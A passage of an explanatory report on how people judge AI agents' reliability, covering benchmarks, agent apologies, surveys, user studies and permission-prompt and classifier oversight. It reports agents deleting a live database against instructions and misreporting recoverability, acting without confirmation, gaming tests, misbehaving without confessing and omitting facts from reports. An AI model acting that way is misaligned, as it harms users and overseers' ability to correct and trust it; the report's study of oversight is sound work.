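Few users study benchmarks, but they see scores in product launches and news reports. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, shows how a score can be taken as evidence of competence. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software faults, and calls the benchmark "a reliable proxy for the general issue of coding competency". In support, it says that most of the people its author meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI.

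That is reasonable evidence that models have become very useful for programming, but it doesn't mean an agent will get 94 out of 100 of a particular company's programming jobs right. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why scores tend to overstate usefulness. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, which raises scores without necessarily improving the models' other work.

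The tests can also be unsound. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently looked at eight benchmarks and judged one verified and three flawed, but found too little information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and flaws can lower scores as well as raise them, as the faulty answer keys in τ-bench did. But a customer who sees a score in an advertisement can't tell whether the benchmark behind it was sound.

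Private tests can also mislead the companies that run them. Rabanser and colleagues list three systems that failed in public after being judged capable in internal assessments. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

Presenters also choose which demonstrations to show. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, a presenter who records up to five attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one success (pass@5). The viewer sees a flawless run, just as they would from an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. Even an honest live demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because a single success is only about twice as likely from the 99% agent as from the 50% agent.

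Users can get much better evidence by repeating a trial. The 99% agent has a 95% chance of succeeding five times in a row and the 50% agent has a 3% chance, so an agent that succeeds all five times seems very unlikely to be the weaker one. It could still be an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, which has a 59% chance of the same result. Five trials on tidy sample files are also weak evidence of how an agent will handle a messy folder.

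### Apologies and explanations after a failure

After causing damage, an agent often writes a frank first-person apology and an account of what went wrong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database listed the rules it had broken. Such messages can make an agent seem more competent than it is, because people associate analysing a mistake with being able to avoid repeating it.

An agent's explanation of its action is weak evidence of the cause, as in the PocketOS case, because the model has no reliable record of the internal computation that produced the action. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), an Anthropic study that traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, shows how far an explanation can diverge from that computation. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The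 model got the sum right, but when asked how, it wrongly said it had added the units and carried the 1, as taught in schools.

A model's explanation after a failure may well be just as conventional. A person who had deleted the wrong folder would say "I acted without checking," so a model is likely to write that too, whatever the real reason. The logs are better evidence of the cause. In the September case, for example, the record of deletions and the way Windows junctions work explain the loss better than any statement of regret.

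The agent's account of the damage can also be mistaken. In July 2025, Replit's agent damaged a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who reported that the agent had told him he could not restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

An agent's apology also provides no evidence that the failure won't happen again. A person who apologises usually remembers the incident and has reasons to avoid another, such as embarrassment or fear of dismissal. A deployed model does not normally learn from a conversation, so its next session starts with no record of the apology unless the scaffold has saved a note. Even a saved note is only another instruction, like the one PocketOS's agent broke, so it protects the user less than a limit on what the agent can do.

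An agent's report of damage is still useful when it comes promptly. Claude told Baude which files it had deleted, so he knew where to look and could check the claim. Such a message is a good reason to investigate, but its explanation of what happened is best treated as a guess.

### What developers say they want

The leading developers have published standards that forbid much of this behaviour. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company revised it in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the revised Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the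 model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the previous version. The new version tells models to keep their actions legible to the people overseeing them, to seek clarification where needed, and to check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection. But it also lets users override the rule that models should control and communicate side effects, which previously nobody outside OpenAI could do. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give models little guidance on difficult cases. Deciding how prominently to mention ten repeated training runs is one such difficult case for an agent.

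Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Claude may decline part of a task or say that it sees no way to do the task as specified, but it should not deliver a poorer result while pretending otherwise.

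Fable 5's write-up in Epoch's test fell short of that standard. Sol's omission of its repeated runs would breach OpenAI's honesty value, but Sol came out before the October revision, so the test can't show whether the new text helps. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the updated Spec and is looking for training methods that would help. These documents are therefore good evidence of what developers are aiming for, but they do not describe how a product actually behaves.

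### Agents that ask and agents that own up

Agents also make their limits easier to see when they stop to ask questions. Anthropic's study of Claude Code's use found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of the stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 11%, Claude asked for approval before taking an action. These stops give users a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it does any damage.

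The figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments. An agent can ask about the page-number format and then delete the syllabus without asking. Its earlier question may even make users more confident when it doesn't ask, because they expect it to speak up when it is unsure. That expectation is reasonable only if the agent tends to ask when it is about to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found weak discrimination on GAIA, which suggests that agents often can't tell when they are about to go wrong. Asking more often would not fully solve the problem, because too many requests for confirmation make an assistant less useful, as Mirsky and colleagues point out.

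OpenAI researchers have had some success in training models to admit misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a separate report after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded this report only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut did not lower the answer's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must have been higher.

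The method avoids the mistake in Google's training run, where the model received more reward for keeping quiet. It still depends on the grader recognising an honest report and on the model detecting what it did wrong. If an agent has mistaken a stray draft for a chapter, its own record shows no error to report, so its report to the professor will appear sincere but be false.

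## What the public, users and managers understand

People may have heard of AI agents, and even fear them, without knowing which of their own tasks an agent is likely to get wrong. Surveys often group awareness, fear and this practical knowledge under "understanding" or "trust", so it helps to separate four grades of understanding.

| Grade | What it involves | A professor at this grade |
|---|---|---|
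| Awareness | Having heard of AI agents | Knows that some AI products can edit files |
| General worry | Feeling uneasy about AI or distrusting it | Is nervous about using AI for any serious work |
| Naming a failure mode | Describing a recurring way in which agents go wrong | Knows that agents sometimes delete files outside the task |
| Prediction and action | Expecting a failure in one's own task and doing something about it | Realises that the folder holds the only copy of the syllabus, and gives the agent a duplicate |

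People don't always reach the grades in order. Someone can take sensible precautions with an agent without feeling worried about AI. Most of the evidence about the public concerns the lower grades, awareness and worry, because pollsters can measure each with one question. Researchers can measure prediction and action only by observing what people do.

### Awareness and worry

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 96% had heard at least a little about AI and 87% about chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). When asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

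These figures don't show how many people have heard of agents. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may well assume that its mistakes have no effect until a person acts on them.

Worry is common too. The polling firm SSRS describes a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a spring 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the research company Ipsos. In that survey, 52% said AI products made them nervous, and 59% said the products had more benefits than drawbacks. At least 11% must have said both, so people who are nervous about AI products do not always reject them.

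It is also unclear what people are nervous about. Many Americans worry about work, and 64% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Someone who fears unemployment may never have considered that an agent could erase the wrong folder.

### Confidence and knowledge

In the Ipsos survey, 68% of people said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% said they knew which kinds of products and services use it. So at least 15% said they understood AI but did not say they knew where it is used.

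Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. The survey also tested their knowledge by asking all of them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

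People who used AI every day were about 30 percentage points more likely than other Americans in the survey to say they understood the basics, but their average score was only about one point higher. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%. Given that daily users made up 27% of the Americans surveyed, an estimated 51% of the others said they understood the basics, and their average score was about 48%.

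The survey shows that frequent users of AI are more confident than other people but hardly better informed. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't quite establish that, because people who already feel confident may be more likely to use AI every day.

The survey is good evidence that people overrate their knowledge of AI in general, which is what the quiz tested, but weak evidence of how they would handle an agent. Somebody could misjudge half the statements and still know not to give an agent the only copy of a file. The sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

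### What people want from agents

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on how agents should behave. Stanford University ran it with six companies that have a commercial interest in whether the public accepts agents: Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the materials for accuracy.

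Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were happy for agents to do low-risk work but cautious about medical and financial tasks. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalising an action. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

The forum measured what people want once someone has explained agents to them. It did not test how much they knew beforehand, so its results don't show how well a typical buyer, who gets no such briefing, understands an agent. The discussions did point to a need for better public understanding.

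The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the views of more than a thousand people in several parts of the world. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking made them slower. The post does not explain how the project chose its participants, so the exact share is uncertain.

People can sensibly want to approve an agent's actions without understanding much about how agents fail. But approval protects them only if they can recognise a bad action when the agent proposes it. For example, someone who asks to approve a bank transfer still has to notice if the account number is wrong.

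### What users say they fear

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of 2,026 American adults surveyed used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, ran the survey.

That figure is hard to believe if "agent" means a system that acts on its own. In the Rutgers survey a few months earlier, only 72% of Americans had ever used a major AI tool of any kind, so nearly all of them would have to be running agents every week for the figure to be right. More likely, many of SEON's respondents counted ordinary chatbots as agents, which would mean that many people still don't know what an agent is.

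Half the respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details for a purchase they had requested, and only 15% would share financial information with one. When SEON asked for their main concern, 20% named a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts, and another 20% named the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. Both are real failure modes, so the survey is some evidence of the third grade of understanding.

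But both concerns involve the kind of risk that SEON's products address. Bacudo doesn't mention the fear that an agent might misread a request and do the wrong thing. People may worry about that too, since 42% said that being able to reverse mistakes would increase their trust.

The survey also found that 43% were not confident they could tell whether an agent's request for information or account access was legitimate. Among baby boomers, 61% had little or no confidence, compared with 28% of millennials. SEON did not test people's ability to tell, so millennials may be better at it or only more confident.

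Many people also realise that AI can be wrong. In a spring survey of 1,099 American citizens by YouGov (2026), 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it not much or not at all. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults that summer, only 20% said it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate.

This awareness does not always lead people to check. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. The network conducted the poll in May with the research company Morning Consult. Some of those answers were no doubt too trivial to need checking, such as suggestions for using leftover rice. The poll surveyed different people from the other two, so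 it can't show whether those who distrusted AI were the ones who failed to check.

### What managers say about trust

Managers appear to give very different answers about how far they trust agents. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core* reports that only 6% of 603 respondents said their organisation fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries said they trusted agentic AI.

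Much of the difference comes from the questions. In the Harvard survey, a core process is something like purchasing, from finding a supplier to final payment. Another 43% of the organisations trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, and 39% with supervised uses or complex work outside the core. Together with those that trusted agents with core processes, 88% trusted agents with something, more than the 66% in the other survey.

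Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells software for connecting and coordinating business systems, sponsored the Harvard survey (Fortune, 2025). *'But is that real work?'* (Kulp, 2025) notes that Workato has an interest in presenting coordination between agents as the solution to companies' problems. In a foreword, a Workato executive cites the 6% as evidence of a "profound trust gap" and recommends such coordination. The survey's respondents were also readers of Harvard Business Review whose organisations had at least considered using agents. SAS, a software company that sells AI tools, commissioned the larger survey.

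Neither survey asked managers to predict how an agent would fail. A manager who refuses to let agents handle purchasing would give the same answer whether they had studied the agents' error rates or just disliked the idea.

SAS's earlier survey, *Study*, shows how loosely people can use the word "trust". A third of respondents reported "complete trust" in agentic AI and 48% in generative AI, but only 18% in traditional AI, which is older and better established. The figure for quantum AI, which would run on quantum computers, was 26%. Most of its proposed uses were not yet possible, so those respondents can't have learned from experience that it was reliable.

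In the SAS survey that Semafor describes, decision-makers' top reason for overriding an AI was that it had not sufficiently explained how it reached its answer. They cited this more than twice as often as wrong output. That may be prudent, since a manager often can't tell whether an answer is right and has to look for other signs. But the same manager may accept a wrong answer because it comes with a plausible explanation.

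The Harvard survey gives better evidence that people understand agents' limits. Of the respondents, 31% cited problems with cybersecurity and privacy, and 23% cited the quality of the output. Only 12% said their risk and governance controls were fully ready for agents to handle core processes. If that is accurate, respondents' reluctance to hand over those processes looks reasonable.

A few of the companies interviewed for the report had gone further and planned for failure. Amplitude, which sells data analysis software, started its IT agent on seven simple, low-impact jobs, such as adding new users to online teams. At Jotform, which makes online forms, about 20 customer service employees switched from answering customers to reviewing the agent's conversations. They looked for recurring problems and gave the agent new tools to deal with them. Both companies matched the agent's work and supervision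 to what it could manage, which is what the fourth grade involves. These are hand-picked examples from firms that want to look competent with AI, so they can't show how common such care is.

Even a cautious manager can misunderstand an agent. Michael Collins, chief executive of the investment firm Alumni Ventures, compares agentic AI to a junior employee who needs a lot of supervision at first and earns more trust over time. This is good advice about starting small, but unlike a junior employee, a deployed model does not normally learn from its mistakes, and the company may replace it with a new one that fails differently. Three months of good results are useful evidence of how an agent handles that kind of work, but they don't show that it has improved.

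### First-time users at work

Watching people use agents gives better evidence of whether they can predict failures. To study the gap between how agents are marketed and how people use them, Shome and colleagues first collected 102 consumer products sold as AI agents and recorded the companies' claims about them. They sorted the claims into three overlapping groups: orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (such as making slides or websites) and insight (research and recommendations).

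The researchers then recruited 31 people who had never used an agent, though most often used chatbots and similar tools. In a one-hour video call, each person attempted two of three tasks with Manus or OpenAI's Operator while thinking aloud. The tasks, one for each group of claims, were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and work out how to spend $2,000 on the participant's own development. The researchers had checked that the agents could do all three.

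Most participants got a reasonable result, and they liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100 across tasks and products. Manus did much better on the slides task, while Operator did better on the holiday task. Of the 31 participants, 14 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. The researchers found five barriers to using the agents well.

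| Barrier | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't work as the user expects | Some people typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the next one later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job |
| The agent presumes trust it has not earned | It asked for access to accounts, or planned a trip without asking whether the traveller wanted one bed or two |
| The agent doesn't adapt to how people like to work | Some users wanted a say in every slide and others wanted only the finished set, but the agents tended to rush ahead |
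| Communication takes too much effort | Long activity logs buried the important steps, and users struggled to put all their preferences into words |
| The agent is poor at judging its own progress and limits | Operator froze without an error message, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist |

Several people did not notice when Operator was failing. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing", and suggested that their own ignorance of the platform might be the reason. Others blamed their computer's security settings or decided that a website was incompatible. Another participant mistook a request to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides for a request to make the slides themselves.

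People who can't recognise a failure while it is happening are unlikely to have predicted it. Participants mostly learned what the agents could do by looking at their output, and only one task at a time. That is a reasonable way to find out how well an agent makes a slide deck, but finding out this way that an agent can delete a database could mean losing the data.

The high satisfaction scores are also weak evidence that participants understood the agents. Participants rated the agents generously even when tasks failed, perhaps because agents were new to them. A company that relied on customer ratings could easily miss serious difficulties its users were having.

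Some of these problems may fade. Everyone in the study was a beginner, OpenAI has since built Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and newer agents may get stuck less often. Shome and colleagues accept that experience and better models will help, but argue that users will still need to delegate, supervise and recover from errors. Beginners also still matter because companies such as Meta are now selling personal agents to people who have never used one. The study was limited to relatively young participants in the United States and did not compare agents with chatbots.

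### When the agent works against its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice that something was wrong with an agent. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave each three of nine tasks in a simulated workplace. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email and booking transport. The researchers had tampered with the agent in every task so that it would serve its user badly, for example by ranking the wrong candidate first.

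Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt able to perceive problems with AI, and 75.9% said they often checked its work. Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a problem. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified it.

These two figures come from the group with the weakest protection, a single disclaimer at the start. Of all participants, 14.1% noticed. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, and only the second set produces the overall figure of 14.1%.

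The percentages may also refer to tasks rather than people. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. That would fit with people noticing a problem in 14.1% of tasks, because each person did three. On this reading, more than a quarter of participants caught at least one problem, considerably more than the headline suggests, though nearly three-quarters caught none.

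Participants' confidence did not predict their performance. Those who had rated themselves as good at spotting problems noticed 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the rest, a difference well within chance. People who said they often checked AI's work did no better than people who said they didn't. One participant said they trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for simple errors in the code, which may be what many people mean by checking.

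Knowing that an error could do great harm did not help people much in finding it either. Participants rated the medical report task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the problems in it. Li and colleagues call this an awareness-action gap.

### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced computing skills noticed fewer problems than other participants. Among those who saw only the initial disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for experts and 9.6% for other participants. In a task about choosing a software library, no expert noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of other participants. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent itself is working properly.

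This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The main comparison involved 69 experts and 114 others, and a gap of under three percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups this small. Experts also did slightly worse in the other two groups, which is suggestive, but those groups were even smaller. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection. The difference by education was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for everyone else.

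The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that people who knew their task well got better results from Claude Code, because the two studies tested different skills. An accountant who knows what a correct reconciliation looks like can spot a wrong total, but that knowledge doesn't help much if the total is right and the agent has sent the figures to the wrong person.

### What the warnings did

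The three groups in the experiment saw different warnings.

| Warning | Share who noticed a problem |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A small icon and reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people who got the initial disclaimer noticed it. The interrupting alert worked best, and it also raised the share who correctly identified the problem from 2.7% to 17.2%. But the researchers knew which outputs were suspicious, an advantage a real product might lack. Even with an alert at the right moment, people missed the problem three times out of four.

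The alert helped far more when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, 50% of people noticed a problem when shown the alert, compared with 9.8% when shown the disclaimer. For email, the alert raised the figure only from 9.3% to 15%. A person can quickly open a cited web page, but checking whether an agent has handled a mailbox properly may mean reading most of the mailbox.

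Participants who saw the reminders or alerts and still missed the problem often said afterwards that the warnings had made them trust the agent more. One said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

People are probably more careful than the experiment suggests. Participants were doing invented jobs for €9 an hour, their own money and data were not at risk, and a tutorial had encouraged them to concentrate on the task. But most of them were educated people who used AI often, and the general public might do worse. Because every task involved a tampered agent, it is also unclear how many people would have reported something unusual about one that had not been tampered with.

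### Is a wary public already protected?

Someone might object that the public has not been misled, because people who already distrust AI hardly need to be told that it can fail. Half of SEON's respondents wouldn't let an agent use their credit card, nearly half of Americans doubt that AI gives accurate information, and fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole, according to Rutgers.

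A person who never gives an agent access to a bank account can't lose money that way, even if they don't understand prompt injection. People who distrust AI's accuracy are also partly right, because agents do make mistakes.

People who distrust an agent in general still need to know where its mistakes are likely to be. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 10 wrong. A wary user who checks 30 jobs at random will find three of the mistakes on average. Another user knows that the agent tends to go wrong when it has to tell a draft from a final version. If 30 of the jobs involve that choice, and they contain 8 of the 10 mistakes, this user will find eight by checking those 30, and so may be much safer than the first user even while trusting the agent more.

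A user who expects one job in ten to fail has the right overall level of trust but may not know which job will fail. This distinction resembles the one between calibration and discrimination in agents.

The Li study gives some direct evidence that distrust alone does little to help people notice problems. Participants with lower trust in AI before the experiment noticed problems 8.2% of the time, and those with higher trust 8.3%. In a second comparison, the people who caught a problem had started with slightly lower trust, averaging 3.68 out of 5, than those who caught none, who averaged 3.96. Even if this difference is real, many sceptical participants noticed nothing.

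Distrust during the task had a much stronger link, with low-trust users noticing 23% of the time and high-trust users 7%. Noticing may be the cause of the distrust, though, since people who notice something odd are likely to trust the agent less. Bad experiences with AI may also help people notice. Participants who had run into problems with AI before, or were unsure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those who had not.

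People can also be wary of the wrong thing. Someone who refuses to give an agent any financial information may happily let it tidy a folder of family photographs, because the job doesn't involve money or strangers. Most of the fears in SEON's survey would not have helped William Baude, whose agent deleted his notes without a scammer being involved.

### Trusting agents too little

People can also trust an agent too little. If a user gives the agent in the earlier example none of the 100 jobs, they avoid 10 mistakes but lose 90 good results. That is sensible if one of the mistakes could destroy a business, but not if the jobs are first drafts that somebody will read anyway.

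Some people seem to underestimate AI. Stanford HAI describes a forecasting project that compared the public's expectations with those of experts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts can be wrong too. The public gave AI a better chance of solving a major mathematical problem than the experts did, and AI has since proved famous theorems. People who expect slow progress don't necessarily distrust today's agents, but they may be slow to notice that a job has become safe to delegate.

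In the sessions Shome and colleagues observed, one participant assumed they had to supply the source material for their slides, and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. The same person said they would plan a trip by hand first and then compare the agent's version with their own. That is a good way to test the agent on a first holiday booking, but if they kept doing it for later trips, they would be doing all the work twice.

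In SEON's survey, 23% said that nothing would increase their trust in an agent, so further evidence may not change their minds. Some may have made a considered choice about privacy or about who should make decisions, which better reliability would not affect. Others may have formed a single opinion of all agents, and would then be as unwilling to give an agent a harmless task as a dangerous one.

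The same person can trust an agent too little with one task and too much with another. For example, they might refuse to let it buy a train ticket, even though they would see a mistake on their bank statement and could probably get a refund, but let it work unsupervised in a folder that has no backup.

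## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Someone who can't predict how an agent will fail may still be able to stop it in time if the software shows them what the agent is about to do. Permission prompts and activity logs both rely on people to judge the actions they see, which means reading each one, working out its effect, comparing that with what they wanted, and refusing if the two don't match. But a person can click "approve" in a second without doing any of this, and the agent will carry on just as it would if they had.

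### Why people approve what they haven't judged

Frequent permission prompts give people a reason to stop reading them. If one prompt in a thousand is for a harmful action, a user who approves everything is right 999 times, and each harmless approval makes the next prompt seem less worth reading. This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software developer who worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

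People can also miss mistakes when they do read the prompts, because prompts usually show a command and not its effect. A command to delete a folder called "old", for example, doesn't show whether the folder holds the only copy of a syllabus. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveyed research and commercial products, found that most prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a preview of the changed lines, accompany file edits but not commands.

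Checking the finished work may not reveal an agent's mistakes either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may not appear in the code it produces. An agent could upload a file of passwords and still write a program that works.

One remedy is to review a command's effects before they become permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the user's files, reports what changed, and undoes the changes if a reviewer rejects them. In two tests, this system had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than six existing ones. But the reviewer was a language model, so the tests can't show whether people would judge effects better than they judge commands.

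Errors that build up over many steps are even harder to catch, because they may not be visible in any single prompt. If an agent has mistaken a stray draft for a chapter, each later request to change a page number looks reasonable by itself. To notice the mistake, the professor would have to remember which file the agent read several steps earlier and realise it was the wrong one.

### How often users refuse

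Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for harmless actions, so a user who read every one closely might also approve 97% of them. The 39% doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans, because many who rejected a plan may have wanted a different approach. Still, a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and the contrast suggests that people will engage with a request they can understand.

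Many users have also removed some of the prompts, so "manual" approval no longer covers the commands that could do the most damage. In June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed it to run any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

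### 1,053 testers and a dangerous command

To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

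| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added almost nothing to it. Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

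Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's success rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Those who got through 50 or more prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

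The testers were probably less careful than developers are with their own work. They used an environment set up for the study, so none of their own projects were at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made some more careful and led others to assume that nothing in the study could do real damage. But the dangerous command did not come from the agent's work, so it may have been easier to spot than a real mistake.

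Developers protecting their own projects could therefore reject well over 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even at three times that rate, they would still approve about six in ten. Li and colleagues, who have no product to defend, also found that most people missed the problems in a tampered agent's work.

The 89% figure for auto mode calls for more caution because Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, which may be easier for a classifier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

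Some of those 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them. So attentive people do stop some dangerous actions, and the classifier may have allowed some of the same ones. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier but has not published a newer result for real cases of this kind.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

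These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the system flags each kind of session. Suppose it flags one manual session in 100 and three auto mode sessions in 100. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

At that time, users also had to choose auto mode themselves. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the "manual" sessions may also have had rules that let dangerous commands run without a prompt. The experiment with testers is therefore much better evidence that people review commands poorly than the flagged sessions are.

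### Reading the record of a finished task

A user who doesn't watch an agent's every step can still read the record afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

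In the first study, participants used the agent for three set tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts got it wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, as happened to six participants. Three of the six noticed but still didn't reach the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

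The second study replaced the long record with three kinds of summary and asked people whether a finished answer was correct. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart encourages this reasoning. For example, it can show that the agent looked up a ticket price without showing that the price was for the wrong day.

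In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and compared this new display with the original one. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the original. The detailed results imply that both extra correct judgements were about answers that were right. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

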